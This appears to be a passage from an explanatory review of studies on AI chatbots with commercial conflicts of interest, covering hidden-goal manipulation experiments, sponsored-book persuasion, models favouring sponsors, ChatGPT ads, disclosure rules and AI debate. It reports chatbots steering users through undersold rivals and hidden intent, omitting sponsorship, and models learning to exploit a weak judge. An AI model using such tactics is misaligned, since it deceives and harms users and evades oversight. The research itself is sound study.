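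Participants rated the options before and after a conversation with GPT-4o. One version of the model tried to help them, another had the hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics.

| Version of GPT-4o | Moved to a harmful option: purchases | Moved to a harmful option: emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
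| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(These are the figures from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives slightly different ones for purchases.)

The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. The figures include people who already preferred one harmful option and switched to another, which partly explains why they are so high even for the helpful version. Nobody spent any money, and the products were imaginary. The fund study gives better evidence of how people act, because investors' choices affected their pay, though only by a few pence.

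Few people seemed to notice the hidden goal. In their comments about the purchases, 13% of those who had talked to the version with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of influence, and 87% called it helpful. The tactics made people more suspicious, and 29% of those exposed to them mentioned signs of influence. The researchers didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, so more people may have had doubts they didn't write down.

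Looking for manipulative language may therefore be a poor way to find harmful chatbots. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in experiments on finance, health and public policy, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The results also differed between topics and countries, so a bank regulator couldn't safely rely on tests from another field or country.

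### Rules that go beyond disclosure

Greubel and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't rely mainly on disclosure and sceptical customers. The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not to say whose interests the system serves. The Act's ban on manipulative systems applies only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Steering a customer to a fund that pays 2% less might not count as significant harm.

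European financial law is stricter. A firm whose chatbot recommends a fund based on a customer's circumstances would generally be giving investment advice, and would have to act in the customer's best interests. The firm is also not allowed to reward its staff for recommending one product when another would suit the customer better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to programming a chatbot to favour a product.

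In the United States, brokers can't meet their duty to ordinary customers through disclosure alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates them, has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in the customer's best interest.

Greubel and colleagues also propose that firms check for products that pay less than an equivalent alternative in every outcome. A firm could recommend such a product only after documenting why it was right for that customer. This rule would have blocked all the harmful recommendations in their experiment. But real funds tend to differ in more than their fees, so a bank could often find another feature to justify recommending the more expensive one.

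They also suggest auditing a chatbot when its customers are unusually dissatisfied. But investors who had talked to the neutral chatbot rated its advice only slightly lower when it promoted the worse fund (3.75 out of 5) than when it promoted the better one (4.08). For the bank's chatbot, the ratings were 3.76 and 3.98.

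## A shopping chatbot that favours sponsored books

A "Sponsored" label would have shown the investors in the fund experiment which fund paid the bank more. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested such labels on e-books that a chatbot was promoting, and more than half of participants still chose one of those books.

The experiment took place in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each looked through a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average, and picked one to receive afterwards. (The researchers later had to pay out the price of the book instead, but nobody knew this at the time.)

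Some participants used an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time. Two randomly chosen books on each page counted as sponsored and appeared at the top. The other participants described what they wanted to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. For each request, the chatbot received the five closest matches in the catalogue, one of which was randomly chosen as sponsored, and showed the sponsored book first.

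| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, so the large increase came from the instruction to persuade. If 26.8% of people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, the persuasive chatbot changed the choice of nearly half of the rest, and the chatbot that hid its intent changed the choice of about a fifth.

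The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, but this drop could be due to chance. The labelled version also ran two weeks later, with newly recruited participants, so the comparison is a little less reliable. The labels could have had a larger effect, because the margin of error includes a drop of about 12 points, but even that would have left nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

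### How the chatbots sold the books

The conversations suggest why the labels had so little effect. Salvi and colleagues had three language models check each book description for a list of sales tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three found it. The persuasive chatbots rarely gave clearly false praise, but they used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books than for the others, by 96 percentage points. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's own tastes more often, by 65 points. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and scored higher on a measure of confident language.

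The chatbots also added caveats or discouraging remarks to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often. These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. This doesn't prove that they caused the choice, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation, and some readers may have prompted both more caveats and more persuasion. Superlatives were so common that the analysis could hardly have detected any effect they had.

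In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a hedge was trustworthy because only the honest adviser ever hedged about the product that paid a commission. But a conflicted adviser has a reason to hedge about that product's rivals. If a chatbot that earns money on the second savings product tells the saver that the first "may not suit everyone", she learns no more than if it had praised the second.

A label doesn't solve this problem, because it prompts readers to be careful about only one book, and the chatbot has also made the other four sound dull. Someone who ignored all the praise for the sponsored book would still be comparing it with four undersold books. The labels also barely changed the chatbots' tactics, except that some now presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

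Chatbots told to hide their intent were more restrained. The difference in personal appeals fell from 65 points to 33, and the difference in flat descriptions fell from 42 to 8. These and other changes in tactics and wording account statistically for nearly all of the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%. An operator that wants to hide its chatbot's intent therefore has to give up some influence, in this case about a third of its sponsored choices.

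### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so a person who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Most of the failures were of this last kind. When the chatbot persuaded openly, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but 80.1% of the books those participants named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% noticed bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. On the search page, the few people who suspected bias did little better than guessing, with 24.4% correct.

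The score of 35.1% with labels looks surprisingly low, since the answer was printed next to the books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the way the chatbot described each book. Some participants may also have answered "no" because they didn't consider openly labelled promotion to be bias. The low score is therefore weak evidence that people overlooked the labels.

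### A dollar or the book

Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant a choice between the book and $1 in cash. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences were not significant. They take this as a sign that the chatbots had convinced participants, because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money.

But most people in every version preferred a dollar to a book that sold for at least $2.99, so few can have cared much about the book they chose. A simpler explanation that also fits the result is that people would have been equally happy with any of the five books, so they had no reason to value the sponsored one less, whether or not the chatbot convinced them of anything.

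Next, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points with each of the three persuasive chatbots and by 3.2 points with the neutral one. It fell by 1.2 points with the search page, which could be due to chance. With the openly persuasive chatbot, the drop equalled about one in seven of those who had first kept the book.

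The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, even though they already knew which books were sponsored. The explanation described the experiment as a study of manipulation, and that description may have affected them more than the labels had.

Because sponsorship was random, the experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people, but not that they got worse books. Sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and each was among the five closest matches to the reader's request. In the fund experiment, by contrast, one fund was certain to pay less. Real sponsors are not a random fifth of sellers, and may be those whose products suit the customer or those with the largest profit margins to spend on promotion.

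Choosing a free book also has lower stakes than investing savings. A reader with five appealing options loses little by taking the chatbot's favourite, and so has little reason to resist. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one kind of product in one session, and that repeated use could make people more trusting or more sceptical. They also note that a real advertiser could tailor promotions to each person's tastes, which might make them more effective.

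### When models can choose between customer and sponsor

The five models did not differ significantly in how often they persuaded people to choose sponsored books. With only about 80 participants per model in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Models differ much more when their instructions leave them a choice, as Wu and colleagues found with the flight-booking assistants described earlier.

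Wu and colleagues set out seven situations in which a sponsor's interests conflict with a user's. They based these on American advertising rules and on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as being truthful, relevant and as informative as necessary. The table shows how often four of the models favoured the sponsor in each situation.

| What the model did | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
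|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | 28% | 50% | 37% | 83% |
| Brought up a sponsored flight when the user had asked for another airline | 74% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| Having done so, described it more favourably | 2% | 36% | 19% | 96% |
| Having done so, didn't mention the sponsorship | 98% | 89% | 70% | 37% |
| Having done so, left out the price | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
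| Solved a maths problem but also advertised a study service | 25% | 0% | 39% | 47% |
| Recommended a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | 0–1% | 71% | over 60% | over 60% |

(Some of these figures are averages over different versions of the test. The paper is not fully consistent. Elsewhere it gives 28% to 50% for how often Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight, and 31% for Gemini 3 Pro's study advertisements.)

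No model did well in every situation. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the payday lenders, whose expensive short-term loans can trap borrowers in debt, but it almost never mentioned sponsorship either. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsored flights the most and was also the most open about who paid. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service to someone who needed only the solution to a maths problem, but it usually recommended the payday lenders. A regulator or buyer that tested a model in one of these situations would learn little about how it behaves in the others.

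The models misled users by leaving things out, though they made no false statements about the flights' prices, durations or stopovers. Across all the models tested, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time, although weaker models account for most of the missing prices. Wu and colleagues call these omissions concealment. A model might leave out the sponsorship simply because nobody asked about it, but the user is then as uninformed as if the model had hidden it deliberately.

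### Commissions and instructions

In a further test, Wu and colleagues varied the airline's commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted a formula to each model's recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ wealth) + γ × commission in dollars

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. They are zero at 50% and rise as the probability rises. In this formula, α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is how strongly the cost to the customer counts against recommending it, and γ is how strongly the company's earnings count in favour.

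Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when its extra cost was a larger share of the customer's wealth, but the size of the commission had no consistent effect. The slant therefore seems to have come more from the instruction to favour certain airlines than from the size of the commission. In the numeric cheap-talk game, by contrast, models shifted their reports by almost exactly the bias they were given. The estimates of γ, the effect of the commission, may be too low because a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time can't respond much to a higher commission.

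When customers had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

An operator can try to prevent this by instructing the model to act only in the customer's interest. With many models, this reduced sponsored recommendations, though often not to zero. It had the opposite effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Newer models may respond differently, but an operator can't assume that such an instruction works without testing it. Wu and colleagues therefore want to hold the websites that deploy chatbots responsible for the advice, as well as the companies that develop the models.

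### Which assistants carry advertising

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and that over 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Only people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go, see the ads, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

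Two days before OpenAI announced its test in January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). But Google's AI-written search summaries have carried ads since 2024. Salvi and colleagues also list shopping assistants from Amazon, Walmart and eBay. These assistants can have a conflict of interest even without advertisers, because the companies that run them profit from sales. Wu and colleagues make the same point about chatbots run by travel companies such as Expedia and Booking.com.

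### What separates ads from answers

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian page for OpenAI's announcement of its ad test, explains that the company selects ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with before. For example, someone asking about recipes might see an ad for meal kits.

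EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects ads separately from writing its replies. One system writes the reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries and looks for ads that match them. A language model trained for the task also suggests ads based on the chat. Advertisers can't see the queries, and OpenAI has no plans to show them which prompts led to their ads, according to Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026). That protects users' privacy, but it also means that advertisers can't help outsiders check how the matching works.

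If ChatGPT's ads stay separate from its answers, they resemble the neutral chatbot in the book experiment more than the persuasive ones. They are even further removed from the advice, because the neutral chatbot placed the sponsored book among its own suggestions. In that experiment, moving a book to the front had little effect, while letting the sponsor's interests shape what the chatbot wrote had a large one.

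In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. This is some evidence that people tolerate the ads, but not that the answers are unbiased. Most people in the book experiment didn't notice the chatbot steering them, so their trust might well have stayed high too. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions with and without a relevant advertiser, and check whether the products it recommended or its caveats about their rivals changed.

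In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a newer format, Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking on an ad. Users who open such a chat know that a business is behind it, and they may already be interested in buying. But it would be risky to assume that they will discount the agent's advice just because they know who sponsors it. The readers who saw warnings and labels also knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books, and 55.5% of them chose a promoted one.

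### What disclosure rules require

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive advertising. Wu and colleagues say this can cover a ranking that looks objective but depends on payments from the companies it ranks. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, filed a complaint of this kind against LendEDU, a website that compares financial products. A chatbot that recommends a savings account because of a hidden commission would be deceptive in much the same way. The commission has also warned companies against unfair price comparisons and hidden fees. Wu and colleagues therefore think a chatbot that fails to disclose sponsorship could break the law. Most of the models they tested might have done so if a company had deployed them this way.

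In discussing the labels and warnings now common in online shopping, Salvi and colleagues cite the commission's 2015 policy on ads disguised as other content and the European Union's Digital Services Act and directive on unfair commercial practices. They consider such disclosure necessary but far from sufficient when the sales pitch is part of the conversation. They propose that regulators could require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals, have independent auditors inspect chatbots' instructions, or restrict certain persuasive techniques. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers is a voluntary version of the first proposal.

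The third would be hard to enforce against the tactics that best predicted sponsored choices. A regulator can check whether a chatbot invented an award for a sponsored book, but would find it much harder to prove that a lukewarm sentence about an unsponsored book was meant to sell the sponsored one if the sentence contains nothing false.

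## Second opinions, competing advisers and debate between AI systems

A saver who doubts her chatbot can ask another one. Suppose her chatbot says the second savings product is certainly better, and a rival company's chatbot says the first is. As in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, each chatbot has a 50% chance of being conflicted, and a conflicted one always says "certain" about the product that pays its operator. The two endorsements cancel out, so she should still give each product a 50% chance of being better. But the probability that at least one of the chatbots is conflicted rises from 75% to 96%.

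She would learn far more if the rival's chatbot did not claim that its own company's product was certainly better. Her confidence in the second product should then be 94%, compared with 63% after hearing from the first chatbot alone. How much a second adviser helps therefore depends on what it concedes.

### Biases in the same and in opposite directions

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second adviser to the cheap-talk game. Both advisers know the right answer, and the second hears the first before speaking. Full honesty is still not an equilibrium. The decision-maker gains from consulting both advisers if they are biased in opposite directions, but if they are biased in the same direction, she does no better than she would with the less biased one alone.

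A saver has to choose what share of her £10,000 to invest. If she consults one chatbot, whose operator wants her to invest 12 percentage points too much, her typical error is about £1,900. If she also consults a second chatbot, whose operator wants her to invest 12 points too little, there is an equilibrium in which the first reveals whether the right share is below 17% and the second reveals whether it is above 83%. She then invests about 9%, 50% or 91%, and her typical error falls to about £1,550. She can believe each chatbot when its advice goes against its operator's bias. If the right share is 10%, for example, the first operator wants her to invest 22%, which is closer to 9% than to 50%, so its chatbot has reason to reveal that the share is below 17%.

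Suppose instead that the right share for her to invest is 40%, and both chatbots have an incentive to get her to invest 12 percentage points more than that. If the first recommends 52% and she shows this to the second, the second has no incentive to correct it.

She could ask them separately and follow the lower figure. If one chatbot honestly says 40%, the other gains nothing by exaggerating. But if both say 52%, both get the result their incentives favor, so neither has a reason to go lower. Two chatbots with similar sponsors could exaggerate by the same amount without agreeing to do so.

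### When rivals can prove what they say

Competition works better when advisers can withhold facts but can't invent them. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a shrewd and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing advisers, because she can draw the right conclusion from what one adviser withholds. For someone less shrewd or less informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can be enough if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

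In the experiment with the bank's chatbot, each of the two funds was cheaper on one fee. If each fund had its own chatbot, an investor would hear about both fees. Someone investing 50 units would also hear the full calculation from Fund A's chatbot, and someone investing 100 would hear it from Fund B's. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the general condition for this: the whole truth comes out in equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser has an incentive to reveal it. The condition fails if a third fund is better than both and pays neither adviser.

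Competition can even reduce what people learn. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each firm can reveal whether its drug works well for each patient or reveal nothing.

Each firm sells to 25% of patients if both reveal nothing, and to 34% if both reveal everything. If one firm reveals everything and the other reveals nothing, the first sells to 20% and the second to 40%. Each firm therefore sells to more patients by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing.

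The result changes if each firm can also reveal the facts about its rival's drug, because each then gains by revealing them. Chatbots can usually discuss competitors' products as well as their own, which is a reason for some optimism. But the chatbots in the book experiment used that freedom to make unsponsored books sound dull, which they could do without revealing any facts.

### When the AI systems' aims surround the user's

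Companies that compete for users might together serve them well even if each company's AI system is biased. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when this happens. Their condition is that some weighted combination of the AI systems' payoffs comes close to matching the user's:

user's payoff ≈ *w*₁ × (payoff of AI 1) + … + *w*ₖ × (payoff of AI *k*) + *c*

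No weight can be negative, and *c* is a constant. In mathematical terms, the user's payoff lies in, or close to, the convex hull of the AI systems' payoffs. If each set of aims were a point on a map, the user's point would have to lie inside, or close to, the shape formed by stretching a rubber band around the AI systems' points.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults two AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 10 points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the two payoffs is then the patient's benefit plus 5 points, whichever of the two drugs the doctor chooses. The 5 points don't affect which drug scores higher, so the two biases cancel out.

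Now suppose the doctor could also prescribe nothing. The average still includes 5 extra points for either drug but none for leaving the patient untreated, so the combined advice favours treatment. Giving one system more weight than the other can't remove this bias. Chatbots run by rival banks could likewise argue honestly over which bank's savings product is best and never mention that the customer should pay off her credit card first.

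To see why competition works, suppose the doctor is making worse choices than she could. Better choices would raise her payoff and therefore the weighted combination of the AI systems' payoffs, so at least one system would gain. If that system can tell her what she needs to know, it has a reason to do so, which means the original situation was not an equilibrium.

This requires each company to commit to how its AI system will behave, and the user to know those commitments. Real users don't know them, and an operator can change a chatbot's instructions overnight. Collina and colleagues also prove a version in which the user tests all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best. A hospital could perhaps run such a test, but a saver can't if she has to wait five years to learn how her choice turned out.

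To test whether the condition is realistic, they had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the user, and then under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for imperfect AI systems. The best weighted combination of the rewordings matched the original much better than any single one did. They found the same with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion polls. These results show that a good combination exists, but a user would still have to get its benefit from competing companies. The errors from rewording a prompt are also fairly random and tend to cancel out, whereas commercial biases may all point the same way.

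### Second opinions about coins and dots

In experiments with people, a second adviser without a conflict of interest helps a great deal. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated the coin-jar experiment online, using simulated advice based on the averages from the original. The errors below are differences from the private estimates of the jars' contents made by advisers with aligned pay.

| Advice | Average error |
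|---|---|
| One conflicted adviser, conflict disclosed | $6.49 |
| The same, with the average size of the bias also disclosed | $6.95 |
| One unbiased adviser, interests disclosed | $3.56 |
| One conflicted and one unbiased adviser, nothing disclosed | $3.97 |
| One conflicted and one unbiased adviser, interests disclosed | $2.74 |

Disclosure did little good when people had only one adviser, but it helped when they had two and could use it to decide which to follow. Telling people that conflicted advisers' advice was usually $7.68 too high made no significant difference. Some participants subtracted that amount, but others ignored the advice, which was a mistake because the adviser knew much more than they did.

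People were poor judges of whether they needed a second opinion. Those with no adviser made the largest errors and were the most confident in their estimates (6.1 out of 10), while those with two advisers and full disclosure made the smallest errors and were the least confident (4.7). Robertson doubts that people would pay for enough unbiased advice.

Because the advice was simulated, the conflicted adviser couldn't react to having a rival. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, used real advisers, who advised people on how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. The conflicted advisers knew that the answer was 301 and earned up to $10 if the advisee guessed too high. The advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing within ten of the right number. Some also heard from a second adviser, who was paid only for accuracy and could study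 the whole grid but didn't know the answer.

Conflicted advisers who knew about the second adviser overstated the number of dots by 173 on average, compared with 105 for the others. They also admitted more readily that they had tried to maximise their own pay. Even so, 48% of advisees with two advisers came within ten dots of the correct number, compared with 29% of those with one.

In another experiment, advisees could buy the second opinion, and its quality and price varied. A good second adviser knew the exact answer, and a poor one had seen the grid for ten seconds.

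| Second adviser | Bought the second opinion | Conflicted adviser's average exaggeration | Advisees within ten dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 50 cents | 79% | 70 dots | 80% |
| Good, $3 | 48% | 115 dots | 46% |
| Poor, 50 cents | 53% | 142 dots | 16% |
| Poor, $3 | 18% | 157 dots | 9% |

In one experiment, conflicted advisers exaggerated least when the advisee could cheaply find out the truth. A second chatbot costs little or nothing to ask, but it resembles the good adviser in that experiment only if it knows the answer and has no stake in the choice.

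### One AI advocate or two

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In 2023 Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison. A single expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge can question the expert but hears no opposing argument.

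*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results on debate. Short debates at first failed to help judges answer questions about a text. Michael and colleagues then let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate outperformed consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used a similar set-up and found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

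*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges heard from a consultant who argued for only one answer. The judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. When no one argues the other side, a consultant's extra skill helps wrong answers as much as right ones.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had strong opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite sources. The table shows how often people were right before and after each kind of conversation.

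| Judges | Debate: before, after | Consultancy: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Among the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. Each person also judged about a dozen claims or more, so the 896 sessions are weaker evidence than 896 separate people would be.

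As with the bank's chatbot, the average for consultancy hides two large effects. In the detailed results, people were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued against it. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Scored by the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better, people averaged 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Always claiming to be 50% sure would have scored 0.25.

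Carro and colleagues ran a larger study in which 507 people each judged a single claim about an obscure scientific or technological development. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one or both sides, and about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
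| Debate, followed by a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after an ordinary debate and after the weighted vote were statistically significant, but the improvement on related questions was not. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves people's accuracy and consultancy doesn't, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The people who saw a debate happened to start well below 50% accuracy, so a debate that only confused them into guessing would also have raised their accuracy to 50%. Afterwards they were right nine percentage points more often than the people who had heard a consultant, but with roughly 90 and 80 people in the two groups, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

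Voting seemed to help more than discussion. People who discussed the debate with others were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. People's confidence also somewhat indicated whether they were right. The 28% who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

Part of the benefit of debate may come from each side having to answer the other. In a preliminary test with AI judges, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had two consultants defend their own solutions to programming problems without seeing each other's. Adding the second consultant had no detectable effect on the larger judge and made the smaller one less accurate. The evidence is mixed, since *Confirmation bias* mentions earlier work in which two separate consultants were the strongest alternative to debate. Still, a saver who collects separate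 sales pitches from two chatbots may well learn less than one who asks each chatbot to respond to the other's case.

### Shared errors and claims nobody can check

Two chatbots may also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time about which of two products is better. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they repeat the same source in half of all cases, that figure falls to 86%, and if they always repeat it, the second opinion adds nothing. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked three leading models from different companies about Monica's car, all three were wrong.

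Copies of one model are especially poor at correcting each other. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges true background beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges with true beliefs gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges with false beliefs adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from several companies, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A user who asks the same chatbot again in a new conversation can find out whether its answer is stable, but this is a weak test of whether the answer is right.

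People with two independent advisers may still follow the one who sounds more confident, as Price and Stone's participants did. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues varied how confident each debater sounded, so their results don't show whether a hesitant honest debater would beat a confident dishonest one. Training could make this problem worse. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained by debating in front of a weaker AI judge answered math problems more accurately but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

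Debate is also less useful when the debaters know little that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues report that when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge, debate has not consistently done better than letting the judge answer alone. Two chatbots can settle a disagreement about what a fund charges because either can cite the published fees, which the saver can check. If they disagree about how the stock market will do over the next five years, neither can cite a document that would prove the other wrong.
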